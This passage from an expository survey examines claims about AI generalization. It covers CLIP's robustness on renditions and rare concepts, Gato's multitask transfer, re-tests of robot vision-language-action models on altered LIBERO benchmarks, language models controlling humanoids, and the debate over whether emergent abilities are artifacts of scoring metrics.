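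The researchers then extracted 57 million natural images, which they named LAION-Natural, and trained a CLIP model on them from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same design on a random LAION sample of equal size and on two versions of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced some photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, because some supposed renditions were photographs. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests, in percent.

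| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6 | 42.1 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none of its accuracy on photographs. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, about four points higher than after stray photographs were removed from them.

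The swapped sets are a tighter control than the random sample. The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in having many ambiguous images as well as renditions, so either could explain the drop from 39.6% to 17.8%. The only new images in the swapped sets are clear renditions, and 13 million of them were enough to reverse the whole drop. The researchers did not check whether the renditions show the same kinds of objects as the photographs they replaced, so one confound remains.

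On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, which consist almost entirely of photographs, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. On sketches and other renditions, its effective robustness fell most of the way towards that of ImageNet-trained models. Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings therefore depends on having drawings in its training data, unlike its advantage on new collections of photographs.

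### How much transfer is left

The model trained on LAION-Natural still recognized 17.8% of the renditions. Random guessing would get at most half a percent, since the smallest of the tests has 200 classes. Some of this accuracy may come from renditions that the filter missed. If 2% of LAION-Natural is misclassified, as on the validation images, about a million of its pictures are not plain photographs. But missed renditions do not easily explain why models trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore wrote that CLIP does generalize slightly, but much less than people had assumed.

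OpenAI's CLIP had trained on many styles, though, and a model trained on paintings and clip art may recognize objects in a new style better than one trained only on photographs. Kempf and colleagues studied this with much smaller training sets, in which they controlled which styles and classes appeared. The figures below are from one of their tests, on recognizing sketches of a fixed group of classes. The four other styles are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

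| Training data | Accuracy on the sketches, % |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes that were possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that were not possible answers | 36.9 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the model trained only on photographs and the one trained on the right sketches: (30.1 − 19.5) / (44.3 − 19.5) ≈ 0.43. So CLIP can partly transfer to a new style when its training is diverse. The same pattern appeared with other base datasets and image encoders. However, CLIP failed to transfer to doodles even when trained on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of shared features between doodles and other images.

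The third and fourth rows are relevant to the earlier giraffe example. Adding sketches of other classes to the training data slightly reduced accuracy when those classes were among the possible answers, probably because the model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had been trained on in that style. When those classes were not among the answers, the sketches raised accuracy by 6.8 points. A giraffe sketch in the training data can therefore help a model recognize a zebra sketch, but it may also make the model more likely to answer "giraffe".

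### Common and rare concepts

A model's training data can also contain few or no images of an object in any style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how well the number of training images showing a concept predicts CLIP's accuracy on it. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, most of them objects and scenes. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in the training data where the caption mentioned it and an automatic tagger found it in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, whose training data came from five collections.

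For the CLIP models, average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training images).

With invented values of 10 for both a and b, accuracy is 40% for a concept with 1,000 training images, 50% for one with 10,000, and 60% for one with 100,000. Each further ten points takes ten times as many images. "Exponential data" in the title refers to this relationship, and Udandarao and colleagues argue that "zero-shot" is a misleading name for performance that depends so heavily on prior exposure.

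The trend persisted after the 50 million training images most similar to the test data were removed, so near copies do not explain it. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts.

Neither check shows that frequency itself causes the accuracy. Frequent concepts may be easier for other reasons, such as looking more distinctive or being named more reliably in captions. A direct test would add images of one rare concept in stages, change nothing else, and retrain the model each time. Each point on the graphs also averages many concepts, which can hide large differences between concepts of equal frequency. A count of zebras does not distinguish photographs from sketches, so it cannot replace the experiment with LAION-Natural.

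Udandarao and colleagues also assembled a test of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Part of that gap may arise because one snake or bird is hard to tell from another, however many pictures a model has seen. Among the larger models, accuracy on the rare concepts rose by about 1.6 points for each additional point on ImageNet, so the gap was smaller for better models.

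### Larger models

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one small CLIP design on at most 57 million images and tested only the shift from photographs to renditions. They argue that the result should extend to larger datasets, because the relative loss hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images. That is reasonable evidence for training sets a few times larger, but OpenAI's was seven times the size of LAION-Natural, and later ones were larger still. No comparable experiment seems to have followed at that scale, and one would be expensive, since even the small experiment required about 28 models and 8,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

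Later studies of larger models have used new kinds of test images, which takes much less computation than retraining. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that older tests with distorted images relied on blur, noise and compression, all of which are common on the web. They therefore distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated images, and another covers it with overlapping circles and stars. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new distortions were further from web data than the old ones (about 70 compared with 40).

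They tested 58 vision models, along with the chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran a laboratory experiment with 19 people who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The chat models did poorly on the test, but the best vision models matched or beat the best of the participants. This is serious evidence against the view that large models recognize only what they have seen before. But it doesn't test the original claim, because the pictures began as photographs from ImageNet, and many of the models had extra training on ImageNet. Recognizing a damaged photograph may also require different skills from recognizing a drawing.

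*OODBench* (2026), by contrast, found that current vision-language models still lose a notable amount of accuracy on unusual instances of a category, even when the category is common. Its 40,000 test cases each pair a category with such an instance. The lower accuracy shows that increasing model size has not removed the weakness, but because the training data was not controlled, it cannot show whether unfamiliarity is the cause.

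The robustness claim thus held up for new collections of photographs. CLIP's scores on drawings are weak evidence that it copes with unseen styles, because they were mostly an artifact of domain contamination. Partial transfer to new styles does occur, at least in small models with varied training data, but nobody has measured how large it is in the biggest models.

### Why CLIP remains useful

Most users only need CLIP to work on their own pictures. If those pictures resemble something in the training data, CLIP will often classify them correctly without labelled examples. For example, a museum looking for ships in its paintings benefits because CLIP was trained on paintings.

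In the same experiments, swapping 13 million renditions into LAION-Natural more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. A developer who knows what kind of images a model will be used on can add that kind to the training data, but this does not help with images that nobody expected.

*Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers adapt CLIP to images it handles badly, such as satellite pictures or photographs of closely related varieties. Retraining the whole model on a small dataset can damage the match between images and text that makes CLIP useful. One alternative leaves both encoders frozen and learns a better prompt, replacing words such as "a photo of" with lists of numbers fitted to a few labelled examples. Another adds a small network that corrects the encoders' output.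 Some multimodal chat models also connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture.

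## Generalist agents on tasks and settings they were not trained for

In May 2022, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tested whether one agent can become capable at many tasks, and whether it can then learn more tasks from little extra data. They had much stronger evidence that it could perform many tasks than that it could learn new ones this way. The evidence for later robot models had a similar weakness, because many of them scored highly on tasks they had been trained on, with the objects in almost the same places.

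### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer with 1.18 billion weights that predicts the next token, as a language model does. To feed it such different data, Reed and colleagues put everything into a common format:

- Text: a whole number from 0 to 31,999 for each word or piece of a word.
- Images: patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converts into lists of numbers.
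- Button presses and other discrete choices: whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles and other continuous values: a number between −1 and 1, sorted into one of 1,024 equal bins, which have the token numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a joint movement with the value 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. When Gato controls a robot, the sequence contains the camera images and joint readings, then a separator, then the action. Gato produces the action one token at a time, software converts the tokens back into a movement, and the next camera images join the sequence.

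The training loss for a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … is

L = −Σ_l m_l · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_(l−1))

where m_l is 1 if token l is text or an action and 0 if it is an image or another observation. Gato therefore learns to imitate what a writer wrote next or what a recorded agent did next. Most of the recordings came from specialist agents that had each learned a task by trial and reward. Gato itself did no trial and error.

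### What the count of 604 tasks measured

Gato was trained on 604 tasks, of which 596 are control tasks and eight are collections of text or captioned images. The tasks are less varied than one might expect from the total, because 254 of them come from DM Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, and another 110 come from four datasets based on a single suite of simulated physics tasks.

Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale where 0 is a random player's result and 100 is that of the specialist that supplied the training recordings. If a random player earns 100 points in a game and the specialist earns 400, Gato needs 250 points for a score of 50. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks, which the paper reports as "450 out of 604". The 604 includes text and image datasets, but they scored only simulated control tasks this way, so Gato's success rate was slightly higher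 than that fraction suggests.

This result shows breadth, since Gato had trained on every task in the count. By default, it also began each control test with a recording of a successful attempt at the same task. Half of a specialist's score can still be modest. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training batches, so the comparison isn't quite even, but it gives no sign that training on the other tasks helped. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might do better, and said they had kept it small so that it could control a real robot without delay.

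### Whether learning one task helped another

An agent can have multitask ability, meaning it can perform many different tasks, without positive transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. A large enough network could in principle store 600 separate skills without any of them improving its performance on the others.

Reed and colleagues tested transfer separately. They removed all data for four tasks from the training set and pretrained smaller versions of Gato (364 million weights) on different parts of the remaining data. They then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of one removed task. They also fine-tuned a network with no pretraining.

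| Held-out task | Effect of adding other domains to data from the task's own domain | Effect of pretraining only on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Helped | None |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | Helped slightly | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | None visible | Helped |
| Atari boxing | No pretrained version beat the untrained network | No pretrained version beat the untrained network |

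The middle column tests transfer between domains, and only the first two tasks show any. On the apple task, pretraining on DM Lab alone brought the score close to the maximum, so there was little room for improvement. The boxing result counts most against the claim of generality, because the pretraining data still contained dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that boxing looks too different from the other data. With only one task from each domain, the experiment cannot show how common such failures are.

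"A Generalist Agent" reports a much more impressive result with a real robot arm. In all of Gato's pretraining data for block stacking, the robot put a red block on a blue one. The team collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green in under three hours, then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated ones. Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in one of 200. Pretraining clearly helped, but it included about 400,000 episodes of red-on-blue stacking, which probably helped more than Atari or Wikipedia-style text did.

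*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) likewise judged that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one model among its tasks. Later generalist agents also handled a wide range of tasks. One, described in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), controls robots, plays games and operates software, and it picks up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms with 83% success. One agent can therefore do many tasks it was trained on, as claimed, but the claim that it learns new tasks more easily held up in part, mostly where the new task resembled something in the training data.

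### Transfer from one robot to another

Since Gato, much of the work on generalist robots has gone into vision-language-action models. These take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output robot movements. Many start as vision-language models trained on web data and are then trained on recorded robot demonstrations. Their developers hope the models will carry over knowledge of objects from the web data and skills from other robots.

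The best-known test of the second hope is Open X-Embodiment (2023), in which 21 institutions pooled data from 22 robots. The baseline was RT-2, a Google model that had learned from one type of robot. The researchers tested that robot on tasks found only in another robot's data. RT-2 succeeded in about 27% of attempts, compared with about 76% for the same model trained on the pooled data. When they removed the other robot's recordings from the pool, success fell to about 43%. This is good evidence of positive transfer, although the skills were already in the training data and were new only to this robot. CLIP did something similar when it recognized a familiar animal in a familiar drawing style.

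Companies have since made broader claims. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its robot model "learns across embodiments" (different robot bodies) and that this helps it learn skills faster. Yet the following July, Parada (2026) still called moving skills between robot bodies "incredibly difficult" in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

### Re-tests on altered versions of LIBERO

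Researchers commonly compare vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many models score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a model could score well by replaying a memorised movement.

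*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one feature of the simulation at a time: the camera angle, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models and five of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera angle | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
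|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

Across all ten models, success rates fell by an average of about 62 percentage points with a new camera angle and about 60 with a new starting pose. Models with a second camera on the robot's wrist performed better with the new camera angle, but Fei and colleagues had moved only the outside camera, so the wrist camera gave those models a more stable view. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

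Rewording the instructions had only a modest effect, largely because the models made little use of the instructions in the first place. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They then changed which object the instruction named, replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the soup anyway.

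Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. The robot made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and it reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was moved by more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 did not fail completely until about 0.4. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks with changed positions, where the other two scored zero. In another trial, a model that could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove failed when asked to do both in sequence.

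Both re-tests support the charge of memorisation, but Zhou and colleagues' statement that performance "collapses to 0.0%" describes only the worst cases. In Fei and colleagues' results, OpenVLA-OFT averages about 73% over the seven changes, and adding distracting objects did little harm to several models. Zhou and colleagues also write that models are severely sensitive to small changes of wording, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the models ignore nonsense instructions. Both studies tested models fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations, which may have taught them fixed positions that a more varied set would not have. The results are therefore evidence against these fine-tuned models and against LIBERO as a test, but only weak evidence against vision-language-action models in general.

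The high LIBERO scores came largely from testing on the training tasks, so they are weak evidence that a robot understands instructions or can find objects. Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus, the altered version. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without additional training. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, without the large-scale robot pretraining that several of its rivals had. This result is a reason for caution about how much such pretraining contributes. *ΔWAM* also reports that new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain a problem.

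### MultiNet and tests outside robotics

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO change the setting of a robot task. MultiNet, a benchmark project that began in 2024, tests whether action models also work in other fields. Its data contains more than 1.3 trillion tokens and covers robot control, video games, simulated walking, image captions and questions about pictures, according to *An Open-Source Software Toolkit & Benchmark Suite* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

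The first evaluation, *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models on Robotic Learning Tasks* (2024), was an offline test using robot recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection. In an offline test, a model proposes an action for each recorded moment, and the tester compares it with what the robot did. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but it can penalise a sensible movement that differs from the recorded one, and it cannot show whether a model would recover from a mistake. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) summarises the second evaluation, in which models trained on actions transferred better to environments with discrete choices but failed when the visuals or mechanics departed from their training. The project's researchers had also asked whether learning control weakens some of a model's other abilities, which a robot benchmark alone would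 not detect.

### Newer models and unfamiliar scenes

Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model in November 2026, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the type of task. These gains are relative, so the model can improve greatly on a task and still fail at it often. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports, for example, that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

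The most quoted figure is a 96% success rate, from a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技 notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the figure covers. The trial shows that the system can do one useful job reliably outside a laboratory. The factory cell is a new setting, but a very regular one, and the robot can achieve a high success rate there without handling a task that nobody prepared it for.

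General language models now compete with dedicated robot models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models that write and run code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, the model first gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every test episode of three tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

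This design avoids LIBERO's main fault, because a memorised movement won't work when the melody or the shelf changes. It measures how well a model applies what it learned in practice to new scenes of the same task, rather than how well it performs a task it hasn't practised. It also can't show whether the ability transferred from text and code, since outsiders don't know how much robot data OpenAI used in training. Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. In Anthropic's own tests, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

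Language models seem to be strongest at following instructions and understanding space, where the LIBERO models were weakest. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that they beat dedicated robot models at both in RoboColiseum, another simulated test, but that all four language models fell behind a dedicated model on general manipulation such as pouring and opening doors.

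Success rates on real hardware are lower but rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot tried each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots, but counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

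## Abilities said to appear suddenly as models grow

No model could unfold XDOF's T-shirt until GPT-6.2 Astra did. When a score stays at zero for several generations of models and then rises, the ability may have appeared suddenly, or it may have grown gradually while the test detected only the last stage. Researchers have disagreed about which explanation is right since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases.

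### The claim and two of its curves

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near random guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it. They measured size mainly by training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Emergence is a claim about generality because developers had not explicitly included the tasks in pretraining. If the claim is right, a larger model can gain skills that nobody planned or expected.

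"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores against training compute for several tasks, including arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3's arithmetic score stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumps at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA makes the same jump at about 10²³ FLOPs.

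Another curve shows scores on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. Versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing. The largest versions, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did much better. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and listed 67 as emergent.

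The MMLU graph has no Gopher model between the 7-billion-parameter version and the 280-billion-parameter version, which took about 43 times as much compute to train. Readers therefore can't tell from the graph whether the score rose steadily or jumped somewhere in that range.

Wei and colleagues accepted that the size at which an ability appears can differ between models. A version of PaLM, another Google model, with 62 billion weights did better than guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed. The researchers also ran two checks on whether the scoring rule could explain the sudden improvements, since many of the tasks gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

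Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer, on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat, so these models were getting better in a way the scores didn't measure. For three tasks that require a written answer, they also tried metrics that give partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE count words shared with a reference answer, and BLEURT uses a trained model to rate the similarity. The jumps remained under all three metrics. Wei and colleagues concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best part of the explanation, especially as multiple-choice tasks showed jumps too.

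### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules could explain most of the reported jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, which requires every token to be right, the expected score is p¹⁰.

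| Probability that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

As p rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from four to one, but the exact-match score goes from 0.6% to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through scaling laws, the finding that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows. If the loss per token for a model with N weights is (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, then

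p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and the exact-match score for an answer of K tokens is about p^K.

The model improves gradually in this formula. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but its curves look much like the published ones.

Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a true accuracy of 0.6% has about a 55% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and a reader might then conclude that it lacks the ability.

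Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly instead. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

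Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the models that Wei and colleagues had discussed, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results instead. They found possible emergence under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei and colleagues had listed, though some of this concentration is expected if many tasks use those metrics anyway. They tested the effect of the metric more directly with LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

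"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used small networks that compress photographs and then reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results by giving a network credit only if it classified several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it did so in any particular language-model result.

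Schaeffer and colleagues also challenged the partial-credit check with simulations in which BLEU and one form of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. BLEU even gives a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because it looks for matching runs of four words. Wei and colleagues had therefore replaced one metric that changes abruptly with others that do the same. The simulations did not include BLEURT, so that part of Wei and colleagues' evidence still stands.

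Despite its title, the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only "some previously claimed" ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reason for caution is that a sum with one wrong digit is useless to anyone who needs the correct answer, so for them exact match is the right metric and the jump is real. The critique does weaken the claim that the jump was unpredictable, because a forecaster could have predicted it by tracking the error rate per digit.

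### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

The formula p^K doesn't obviously apply to MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores on such tasks against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. This gave each curve many points, whereas older graphs often had only two near the jump. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

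Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and the GSM8K arithmetic problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to rise.

Du and colleagues then repeated the MMLU and C-Eval analysis with smooth metrics. The average probability of the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this improvement was no evidence of ability. For one question, the Brier score is

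Σ_j (y_j − q_j)²

where q_j is the probability that the model gives to option j, and y_j is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. Consider two models that ignore the question completely:

- One always puts all its probability on option A. It scores 0 when A is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 + 1 = 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5.
- The other always gives each option a probability of 0.25. It scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 every time.

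The second model answers questions no better than the first, but its score is half as high because it is less overconfident. Any improvement that stops at 0.75 may therefore reflect only a drop in overconfidence, and on MMLU and C-Eval the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold. Du and colleagues also re-examined the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen the jump disappear. They estimated that only the largest model beat the Brier score of random guessing, though they had to infer how the scores had been normalised.

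This is a sound objection to using the Brier score as evidence of gradual progress on multiple-choice tests. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that, in three BIG-Bench tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic result, which relied on edit distance. Du and colleagues did not try a smooth metric on GSM8K, so exact match could still explain the flat part of those two curves.

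Their result also offers a way to convert a loss threshold into a model size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N weights follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of growth removes, N₀ is a constant and α is now positive. If an ability appears at loss η, it appears at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

But forecasters can read the threshold η from the graph only after some model has crossed it. Its value also doesn't carry over to models trained on different text or with a different tokenizer.

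### Giving every model the same practice

MMLU requires a model to read four options labelled A to D and reply with a letter, which is a skill in itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of the jump in scores came from some models having had more practice at this format. They evaluated 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion weights, and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding test-like material to pretraining. For the same compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

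They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. The data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between older and newer models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. To check the method, they fine-tuned only some of the older models, which created a gap of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of the models closed both gaps.

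To study emergence, they used only the older models and tested them at several stages of fine-tuning. They fitted the curve

accuracy = r + a · max(0, log C − e)

where C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, a is the slope and e marks the compute at which scores begin to rise. They also fitted a plain straight line against log C. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that the straight line explains.

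| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise (FLOPs) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, the ability began to appear at a scale about 23 times smaller, that of a model with 410 million weights instead of 6.9 billion. Most of the apparent jump became a straight line. The pattern was the same on GSM8K.

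Switching to the Brier score did not smooth the jump on MMLU, as Du and colleagues had also found, but changing the question format did. In a cloze test, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the lettered options together, and takes the most probable answer as its choice. MMLU scores in this format rose smoothly with compute, and newer models had no clear advantage. Much of the jump therefore came from learning to answer lettered questions rather than from suddenly acquiring knowledge of 57 subjects.

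The format may not explain everything. Du and colleagues point out that their models' scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the start. They suggest that scores stayed flat on MMLU because its questions are harder. Format and difficulty could both matter if unfamiliar formats do more harm on hard questions, but neither study tested this.

Equal practice before testing is a fair way to compare models that developers will fine-tune anyway, but a score after 64,000 practice questions measures what a model can quickly learn to do. A user who types a question into an untuned model cares about the score before practice. The GSM8K result is also harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may teach a small model to solve such problems, whereas practice with the multiple-choice format is less likely to teach it law or history.

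### Predicting a jump before it happens

Recent methods try to measure progress that ordinary scores miss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two of them, including PassUntil, from a team led by Hu. PassUntil lets a model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, then estimates its chance of success from the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts would probably score zero on a normal test, but with enough attempts researchers can distinguish it from one that succeeds once in 500. They can then use the trend across small models to predict how a large one will perform. The method still counts only exact matches as successes, which avoids the weakness of partial credit.

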